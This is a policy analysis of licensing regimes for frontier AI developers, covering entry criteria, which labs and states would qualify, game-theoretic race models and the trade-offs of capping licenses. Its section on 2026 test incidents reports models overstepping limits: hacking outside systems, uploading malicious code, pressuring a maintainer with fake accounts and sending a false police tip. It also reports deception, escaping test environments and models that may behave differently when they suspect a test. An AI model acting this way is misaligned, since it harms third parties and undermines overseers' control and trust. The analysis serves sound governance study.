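Fees work better in large countries. If a competent regulator costs $50 million a year, five developers would each pay $10 million, but a country's only developer would pay the whole amount. A treaty could let neighboring states share a regulator so that this cost alone does not keep small countries out.

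### How criteria decide the outcome in advance

A revenue threshold can exempt a developer from the rules if it determines who has duties, or shut the developer out if it determines who can get a license. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, describes the "Ilya loophole" in an earlier draft law, which would have let a laboratory with plenty of capital but no revenue train frontier models without any duties. The FRONTIER Act closes the loophole by applying its basic duties to anyone above the compute threshold.

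A treaty might require license holders to have $500 million in annual revenue as proof of financial strength. This would exclude universities and public projects with little to sell, however good their safety and security were. Insurance or a government guarantee would prove the same ability to pay without excluding them.

Requiring applicants to own a large data center would exclude most countries because of the cost. An applicant that had to own 100,000 advanced chips in its home state, at $30,000 each, would need $3 billion before paying for buildings or electricity. Yet owning chips doesn't show whether a developer is safe. The treaty could instead let an applicant rent a data center abroad, provided that its sponsoring state took responsibility for the applicant's conduct and the host state admitted inspectors.

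Before they sign, negotiators can check for these effects by listing the developers and states each criterion excludes and asking what danger the exclusion reduces. The $500 million revenue rule would fail this test if insurance gave victims the same protection.

### Objections to licensing itself

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing however well governments write the criteria. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so governments would have to monitor data centers. As training costs fell, the monitoring would have to become more intrusive, and eventually too many people could afford to train a dangerous model for governments to police them all. Their example is Falcon, a leading open model when GPT-4 was state of the art, which they estimate could be trained for less than $1 million. They conclude that licensing would delay the problem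 by a few years at most.

Supporters can answer that even a delay of a few years may be worthwhile. A frontier license applies to the newest models, and while these remain expensive, governments can prepare for others to copy them. Software companies could use the time to fix the flaws that a hacking model would find. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, where Amodei expects attackers to keep a strong advantage over defenders. Given the low compute figures for Claude, the delay may also be shorter than supporters hoped.

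Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that licensing would concentrate power. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one security flaw could affect them all, and a few companies would have great influence over public opinion. They see the industry's lobbying for licenses as an attempt to capture the regulator. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS.

Smith supports licensing but accepts that excessive rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies. The danger is greatest if the treaty caps the number of licenses or sets criteria that newcomers can't afford to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have many academics, companies and nonprofits build and evaluate models. A licensing regime could adopt part of this approach by using independent auditors and admitting public projects.

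In the United States, licensing would also face constitutional objections. Under the First Amendment, courts are suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks, and they have treated computer code as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a license before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

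Defenders of licensing can reply that a training license controls what a model can do, rather than what its developer says. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted the program's function. This argument is stronger for training a model than for publishing its weights, because publishing weights looks more like publishing encryption code.

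Licensing also raises objections about the government's authority. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency has needed clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. A new statute could give that permission, but a president would struggle to find it in existing ones. The Fourth Amendment also limits searches of private property, including those by treaty inspectors, so the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets officials seek a warrant when an owner refuses an inspection.

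These objections probably would not defeat every licensing law, but they affect how Congress should write one. A court is more likely to uphold a law with specific, published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal than one that lets the licensing agency refuse anyone.

### Signs of a badly drawn criterion

Applicants can't prepare for a secret criterion, and they will find it hard to challenge a refusal based on one. The unpublished American framework has this fault. An authority may have good reason to keep individual test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them. It can still publish what the test covers, the pass mark and how to appeal.

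Another warning sign is a criterion that only one firm can meet. A rule that applicants must have two years' experience with models above 10^26 FLOP might admit a single company, even if it sounds like a safety measure. If changing two years to 18 months would admit three more, the drafters should have to explain why those six months matter. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act covers roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but this does less harm because the tier adds duties and does not decide who may train.

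Some criteria are impossible to measure. ControlAI would ban AI that surpasses "human intelligence in general tasks" but names no test for this. Its proposed ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems is also unclear. AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, so a literal reading could disqualify every leading developer. Companies' proposals can be just as vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's June framework for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on thresholds and measurement methods.

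*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts unauthorized access to a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". It also counts a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Two auditors with the same access records should agree on whether someone accessed the weights, but they could easily disagree about how much a deception had raised the risk of catastrophe.

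## Which developers and states would qualify today

Trying three sets of entry criteria on real developers gives an idea of how many licenses a treaty could fill.

- The lenient set requires a model above 10^25 FLOP and a published safety framework, a document explaining how the developer tests for severe risks and what it will do about them.
- The middle set requires a model above 10^26 FLOP, more than $500 million in annual revenue, a published framework and testing by outsiders.
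- The strict set adds security that could stop a foreign state from stealing the model, no serious incident in the past twelve months, and a host state that accepts international inspection.

Most of the compute figures below come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates models' training compute when developers don't publish it. The main source on safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers on evidence up to June 3, 2026.

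No state has agreed to international inspection of its AI data centers, so every developer fails the full strict set of conditions today. The table leaves inspection out to show the effect of the others. "Fail" means the developer fails at least one criterion on the latest evidence, and "unknown" means there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

| Developer | Largest estimated model (FLOP) | Lenient | Middle | Strict, apart from inspection | Main reason |
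|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Pass | Unknown | Fail | Uncertain compute; test incidents |
| OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^26 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Test incident |
| Google | 5.0 × 10^25 | Pass | Unknown | Fail | No recent compute figure; test incident |
| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | Pass | Unknown | Fail | No recent compute figure; test incident |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 5.0 × 10^26 | Pass | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear outside testing |
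| Microsoft | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No compute figure |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | Fail | Fail | Fail | No full framework |
| Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25 | Fail | Fail | Fail | No framework |
| Z.ai | 3.6 × 10^25 | Fail | Fail | Fail | No framework; low revenue |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 | Fail | Fail | Fail | No framework; compute just short |
| Moonshot | 5.8 × 10^24 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Compute too low |
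| Saudi Aramco | 1.1 × 10^25 | Unknown | Fail | Fail | No known framework; compute too low for the middle set |
| LG AI Research | 2.7 × 10^24 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Compute too low |

LG's figure is for EXAONE 4.0, its 2025 model, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which gives 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot's figure is for a model from January 2026, and Epoch AI has no estimate for Moonshot's later models.

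### The lenient set

Five developers, all American, clearly pass the lenient set. Microsoft probably passes too. It has published a framework, and it said in 2025 that it had trained its MAI-1-preview model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would have reached 10^25 FLOP in about 19 days.

Epoch AI estimates that a model from Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to meet the size requirement, but Aramco has no well-known safety framework. G42 in Abu Dhabi has published a framework but has no model on Epoch AI's list. Nvidia, which isn't in the table, appears to have both a large enough model and a framework. The lenient set would fill five to eight licenses, depending on how many of Microsoft, Aramco and Nvidia qualify.

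More developers would qualify if compute were the only criterion. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list included twelve developers with a model above 10^25 FLOP. That is within the range of 5 to 15 developers that the EU safety code's drafters expected it to cover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

The framework requirement excludes the most applicants. Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai meet the compute threshold but have no full framework. DeepSeek meets neither requirement, though its V4-Pro model misses the compute threshold by only 3%, well within the likely error of the estimate.

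The framework requirement is also the easiest to meet. Mistral could write a framework in a few weeks without making its models any safer. xAI passes even though the Future of Life Institute's experts gave its framework a D and found no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. If a framework had to earn at least a C, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still qualify.

Developers can also rewrite a framework after they qualify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. A treaty could require the authority's consent for any such change.

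China could reasonably object to this criterion. The Institute notes that Chinese developers make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they work under binding national rules. The authority could accept a filing with a Chinese regulator instead of a published framework. But the Institute also found that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, so China would have to expand the filing to cover them.

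### The middle set

Only OpenAI clearly meets the middle set of criteria. Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft might, so between one and six developers would qualify for licenses. Brookings estimated that California's law, which uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, covers five to eight companies. Brookings also said that no existing model had reached 10^26 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 exceeded that. The United States Studies Centre also counted three models above California's compute threshold.

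The compute threshold excludes more applicants than any other criterion. Seven of the 13 developers fall short, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have not published enough to tell. OpenAI's pass is uncertain because it depends on GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI now estimates took 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train. An earlier estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 would have failed. OpenAI's newer and more capable GPT-5 took only about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also below the threshold.

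Anthropic could fail to qualify because it trains efficiently. Its Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But Faisal reported that Anthropic has said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, though its largest may have taken more. Epoch AI has no compute estimates for those models, so the figure in the table is for Claude Opus 4, from 2025. Epoch AI thinks that model could have taken anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

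The threshold would also exclude some developers whose models are better than those of developers it admits. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scores 149.7 on the capability index, higher than xAI's Grok 4 at 147.1, although Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute.

A rich applicant could simply buy its way past the threshold. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that costs about $140 million, which is little to pay for a license worth $10 billion. The five largest American labs already have the chips, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates for December 2025:

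| Lab | Computing power, in H100 chips | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Even SpaceX could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days if it used all its chips. The totals have probably grown a lot since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

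Once the treaty took effect, however, a newcomer could not legally train the model it needed to qualify. The 10^26 FLOP threshold therefore works better for deciding who needs a license than as proof that an applicant deserves one.

Requiring applicants to own their chips would be even worse. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Anthropic rents some of its chips from SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. An ownership rule would admit xAI, which got an F for safety, and exclude the two developers with the highest safety scores.

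The revenue criterion currently doesn't change which developers qualify. Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in 2025, and the annual filings of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba show revenue far above $500 million. Fortune (2026) reported annual revenue of only about $105 million for Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, but the company already fails because it has no framework. Revenue could matter more if Chinese developers met the other criteria, since the six leading ones together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

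Outside testing is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute praised OpenAI's external testing, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested several of Anthropic's models. For risk assessment, Google got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. These grades also cover the companies' internal tests, so they don't show how much outsiders could examine.

### The 2026 test incidents

In the second half of 2026, it emerged that models from four leading developers had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests.

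Anthropic disclosed four such cases between July 30 and September 9. Testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

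The UK AI Security Institute had a separate incident in July while testing Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

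In October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

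Other developers had similar problems. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report in December.

Outside testers can cause incidents too. In October, agents in an evaluation involving Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though they accessed no private data. A treaty would have to specify whether such an incident counts against the tester or the model's developer. If it always counts against the developer, developers will be reluctant to submit models for the outside testing that the middle set requires.

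### Whether an incident should disqualify a developer

Anthropic's disclosures are a reason to trust it, because a company with something to hide could have kept quiet. Automatically disqualifying developers over incidents they disclose would punish that honesty. Suppose a license is worth $10 billion and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering an incident that the developer conceals. Reporting the incident would cost the developer $10 billion. Concealing it would cost an average of $2 billion, plus 20% of any fine for the cover-up. The fine would have to exceed $40 billion for reporting to be cheaper.

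The rule would also favor developers that don't look for problems. xAI does not appear in these reports. That may be because its models stayed inside their test environments, or because it tested less or checked its records less carefully. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It would be strange for a safety rule to exclude Anthropic but not xAI.

The argument for disqualifying Anthropic is that only developers who can control their models should get a license. Anthropic reported several break-ins, but reporting them afterwards doesn't undo them. The British replay also suggests that the configuration mistake was only part of the problem, since Mythos 5 attacked even when told the target was real. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their output also more often described it as a test. They might behave worse in situations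 they don't classify as tests.

A better rule would treat a reported incident differently from a concealed one. After a report, the authority could suspend the type of testing that went wrong until the developer had fixed the cause. It could revoke the license for concealment, or for a repeat of the same failure after the fix. The authority should identify repeats by the date of the incident rather than the date of the report, because a developer that searches its old records may report several earlier incidents at once.

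"Serious" also needs a definition. The British incident would not count if the definition requires actual harm, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would all fail if it includes any unauthorized entry into an outside system. The Institute also notes wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI and Google over users' suicides. If those deaths could count, the authority would have to decide whether to wait for the courts to rule.

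OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The decision may show that the safety process worked, because OpenAI gave up a product that failed a test, or that OpenAI had trained a powerful, deceptive model and discovered the problem only afterwards.

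The second reading matters more for a license to develop, which also covers models that are never released. But shelving a model should not count as an incident, because that would give developers a reason to release models that fail their tests. The authority should instead ask what OpenAI changed before it released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

### Whether the strict set leaves anyone

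No developer would qualify for a license today under the strict set of criteria. The inspection condition excludes all 13 developers, more than any other criterion, but governments could meet it by signing the treaty. If they did, the ban on recent incidents would still exclude Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, leaving at most xAI and Microsoft.

Those two might fail the security condition. No developer in the table has publicly shown that it could stop a leading intelligence service from stealing its model weights, and Belfield doubted in 2024 that any AI company could. In practice, the condition would also ban open-weight frontier models, such as those from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, because a foreign state could simply download the weights.

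A treaty that applied the strict conditions from the first day would therefore stop all legal frontier development. Supporters of a pause might welcome that, but negotiators should choose it openly rather than be surprised by it after every application fails. If they want some development to continue, they could let developers start under weaker conditions and set a deadline for meeting the security standard.

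### Which states would qualify

The United States is the only state that clearly has a qualifying developer, enough compute and a capable testing institute. An institute counts as capable here if it has published its own tests of advanced models.

| State | Developers that pass the lenient set | Evidence of compute | Testing institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Five | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Capable |
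| China | None; Alibaba and Z.ai lack frameworks | Models above 10^25 FLOP | A network of institutes; capability unclear |
| United Kingdom | None; DeepMind belongs to Google | No estimate for a British-owned developer | Capable |
| France | None; Mistral lacks a full framework | One developer above 10^25 FLOP | National institute; capability unclear |
| Saudi Arabia | Unknown; depends on Aramco | One developer above 10^25 FLOP | None known |
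| South Korea | None known | No known model above 10^25 FLOP | National institute; capability unclear |
| Japan | None known | No known model above 10^25 FLOP | National institute; capability unclear |

The compute column is only indirect evidence, because a developer can rent chips in another country. Figures on chip ownership are also indirect. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone had roughly a quarter. All five are American but also have data centers abroad.

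The largest known data center is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100 chips. It could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Applicants from other countries could rent some of the rest if the owners and their governments allowed it.

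Small changes could alter the national totals considerably. If Alibaba and Z.ai published adequate frameworks, China would go from no qualifying developers to two under the lenient criteria. France would gain its first if Mistral did the same. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exclude all three companies, unless they have trained larger models than Epoch AI estimates.

Britain has a strong testing institute but no clear applicant. DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, and under the treaty its host state depends on where Google trains the models. Britain could test models for states that lack an institute, even if it never hosted a license holder.

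The states most open to inspection do not host the leading developers. All five developers that clearly pass the lenient set are based in the United States, which did not sign September's call for a body that could verify compliance. Unless the United States accepts inspectors, none of the five can get a license under the strict set, whatever they do about security or incidents.

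## Deciding how many licenses to issue

A cap matters only if it is lower than the number of developers that qualify. The lenient criteria would admit five to eight developers today, so a cap of two would exclude at least three of them and a cap of ten would exclude none. The right number depends on whether rivalry between license holders is more dangerous than the high prices and concentrated power that come with having few.

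### A model of the race

The best-known model of rivalry between AI developers comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so precautions cost a team speed.
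4. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels make no difference.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team would gain by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs.

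The reasoning is simplest when everyone knows everyone's capability. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The runner-up does better by undercutting whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can't be safer than that without being undercut. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%.

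The full solution depends on what the teams know:

| Teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Only their own | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)^n/[(n + 1)µ^n] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)^(n + 1)/[e(n + 1)µ^n] |

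With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| Teams know | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 82% |

These percentages are useful for comparisons but not as forecasts, because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Going from two teams to five adds more risk than going from five to ten. Knowing rivals' progress also adds risk, because a leader in a close race cuts precautions to stay ahead.

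Reducing enmity can help almost as much as removing teams. When five teams know everyone's capability, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 67% to 45%, compared with 42% if three of the teams drop out. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) suggests that developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits, which would make losing the race less bad for them. If the winner gave away half, and its rivals thought those donations 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.625 and the five-team risk would fall to 52%.

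More teams can make the race slightly safer if each knows only its own capability. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. But the risk rises to 34% with ten teams, so this is a poor argument for issuing many licenses.

### Repeated chances of disaster

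More developers could increase the danger even if they ignored each other. If each project has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of n projects does so is 1 − 0.98^n. That is 2% for one project, 9.6% for five and 18.3% for ten.

Real failures would probably be correlated, because developers use similar training methods and hire from the same small group of researchers. If one shared flaw caused every failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 2% however many projects there were. If there were instead a 1% chance of a shared flaw that made every project fail and a separate 1% chance of failure at each project, the chance of at least one failure would be 2.0% for one project, 5.9% for five and 10.5% for ten.

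The argument also assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the other developers could contain a rogue model, having several of them might reduce the danger. The argument further assumes that a single project would be at least as careful as the projects it replaces. If a monopoly became complacent and its risk rose above 9.6%, five independent projects with a 2% risk each would be safer.

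A cap on licenses does not by itself limit how many risks are taken, because one holder that trains five new models could take as many as five holders that train one each. To get the benefit of a low cap, the authority would also have to limit how many large training runs each license allows.

### Speed and restraint

Economists published several new models of AI races in 2026, and most of these models support having fewer developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, the industry shifts toward speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still be exposed to a catastrophe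 caused by a rival.

Their results are also a reason not to severely restrict the remaining firms' computing power. When a market has few firms, extra resources can make each of them safer, because they have enough for both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

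*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race quantitatively over the period between AI that automates the engineering side of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so in Gan's main scenario slower progress is less dangerous.

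A lab that slows down falls behind its competitors in attracting customers, but most of the safety benefit goes to others. Gan measures this benefit as a reduction in cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A lab will accept one more month of delay only if it cuts H by at least 0.050 when there are two labs, 0.083 when there are three and 0.106 when there are four. Labs acting together would accept the same delay for a cut of 0.0025.

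| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 75% for three labs is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With 25% instead, the common rule still lowers the risk, to 3.8%, but by much less. The model also leaves out income from customers during the period and keeps each lab's research share constant.

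In Gan's calculations, a common rule on speed reduces risk far more than removing one lab, but only if governments tolerate a near-halt for years. If they allow a delay of 12 months, the result is only a little better than a race between two labs. The rule must also bind every lab. When one of three labs slows to 0.06% alone, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

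Two developers might slow down without a rule if each could see what the other was doing. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

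In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single disaster rate that summarizes how dangerous racing is. The two most important strategies are pacing, in which firms that are level with each other advance only as fast as safety does, and always racing.

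- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and always racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. An effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so the firms could end up in either pattern. Both would be better off if they both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. If faster safety research raised g to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out the strategy of always racing.

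Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm's new models stay hidden until release, it can build a lead before its rival finds out and responds. In the middle range of hazards, firms may therefore keep pacing themselves only if the delay before release is short enough.

This conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level once, so they can use the information only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other and use the information to punish cheating. The second model is more relevant here because license holders would interact for years. The authority could also tell holders when a rival had broken the agreed pace without revealing exactly how capable the rival's models were.

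Neither result shows that five license holders could pace themselves as well as two. Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, and mutual restraint is probably harder when each holder has four rivals to watch.

### Experiments on racing

There is much less experimental evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, and unsafe choices also earned more each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

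The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 but could then lose everything. The chance of this was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, with a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who had chosen the unsafe option half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

People made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, although the researchers had predicted that they would play more safely at the higher risk. The results also did not support the prediction that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

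Fernández Domingos and Han then explored 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for other patterns. If the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that a participant would do the same were about 83% higher. When both players had just chosen safely, each extra step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This second effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without an adjustment for first-round choices (p = 0.113). The evidence that people copy their rivals is therefore stronger than the evidence for the claim in the paper's title.

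The experiment can't show how adding a third or fifth player would affect the results, and its setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports similar races with language models as the players. In races with three to five players, unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed from model to model. The models were also unreliable players. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs.

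### What competition does to prices

The usual argument for issuing more licenses is that competition lowers prices. Economists often illustrate this with the Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to sell and the total determines the price. If the price of an AI service is 100 minus the total quantity sold, and each unit costs 20 to supply, then n identical firms each sell 80/(n + 1) units at a price of (100 + 20n)/(n + 1).

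| License holders | Price | Profit per holder | Benefit to customers | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 711 | 1,422 | 2,844 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 178 | 2,222 | 3,111 |

The benefit to customers is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. If the price fell to the cost of 20, the total benefit would be 3,200, which is 800 more than under a monopoly. Adding a second license holder recovers 56% of that loss, and having five holders recovers 89%. Most of the gain from competition therefore comes from the first few licenses.

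A low cap also raises the license rent. In the example, a monopolist earns nine times as much as each of five holders. But the example leaves out the cost of training a model. If training cost each holder 300, a fourth holder would lose money, so the market would support only three even if the treaty allowed five.

The benefit of lower prices is small compared with a serious risk of catastrophe. If the figures in the table are annual and each project has an independent 2% chance of catastrophe every year, five holders would produce 711 more in benefits each year than one, but would add 7.6 percentage points of risk. The extra holders would be worthwhile only if a catastrophe cost less than about 9,350, or three years of the market's total benefit. A catastrophe that killed many people would cost far more than that. Governments can also control a monopolist's prices directly, so the case for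 more holders has to rest mainly on something other than lower prices.

### Power, security and racing

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2024) makes a different case for several projects, mainly that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no rival with the expertise and motive to expose its abuses. It would also have little reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And because a government can work more closely with one project than with five, the project and the government would be less able to check each other.

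At worst, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. Someone inside might secretly train the models to obey one person, and fewer outsiders would be able to discover it. A well-designed project could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, and by restricting its own lobbying and investments. But a monopoly could abandon such rules once it was powerful, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

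Davidson and Hadshar see security arguments both for and against a single project. It would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government help. But it would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would attack it earlier and harder, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. By a rough calculation, the single project is safer. If each of five companies had an independent 5% chance of having its model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 23%. A single project would be the worse choice only if its own chance of theft were higher than that, which is more than four times the chance for each company.

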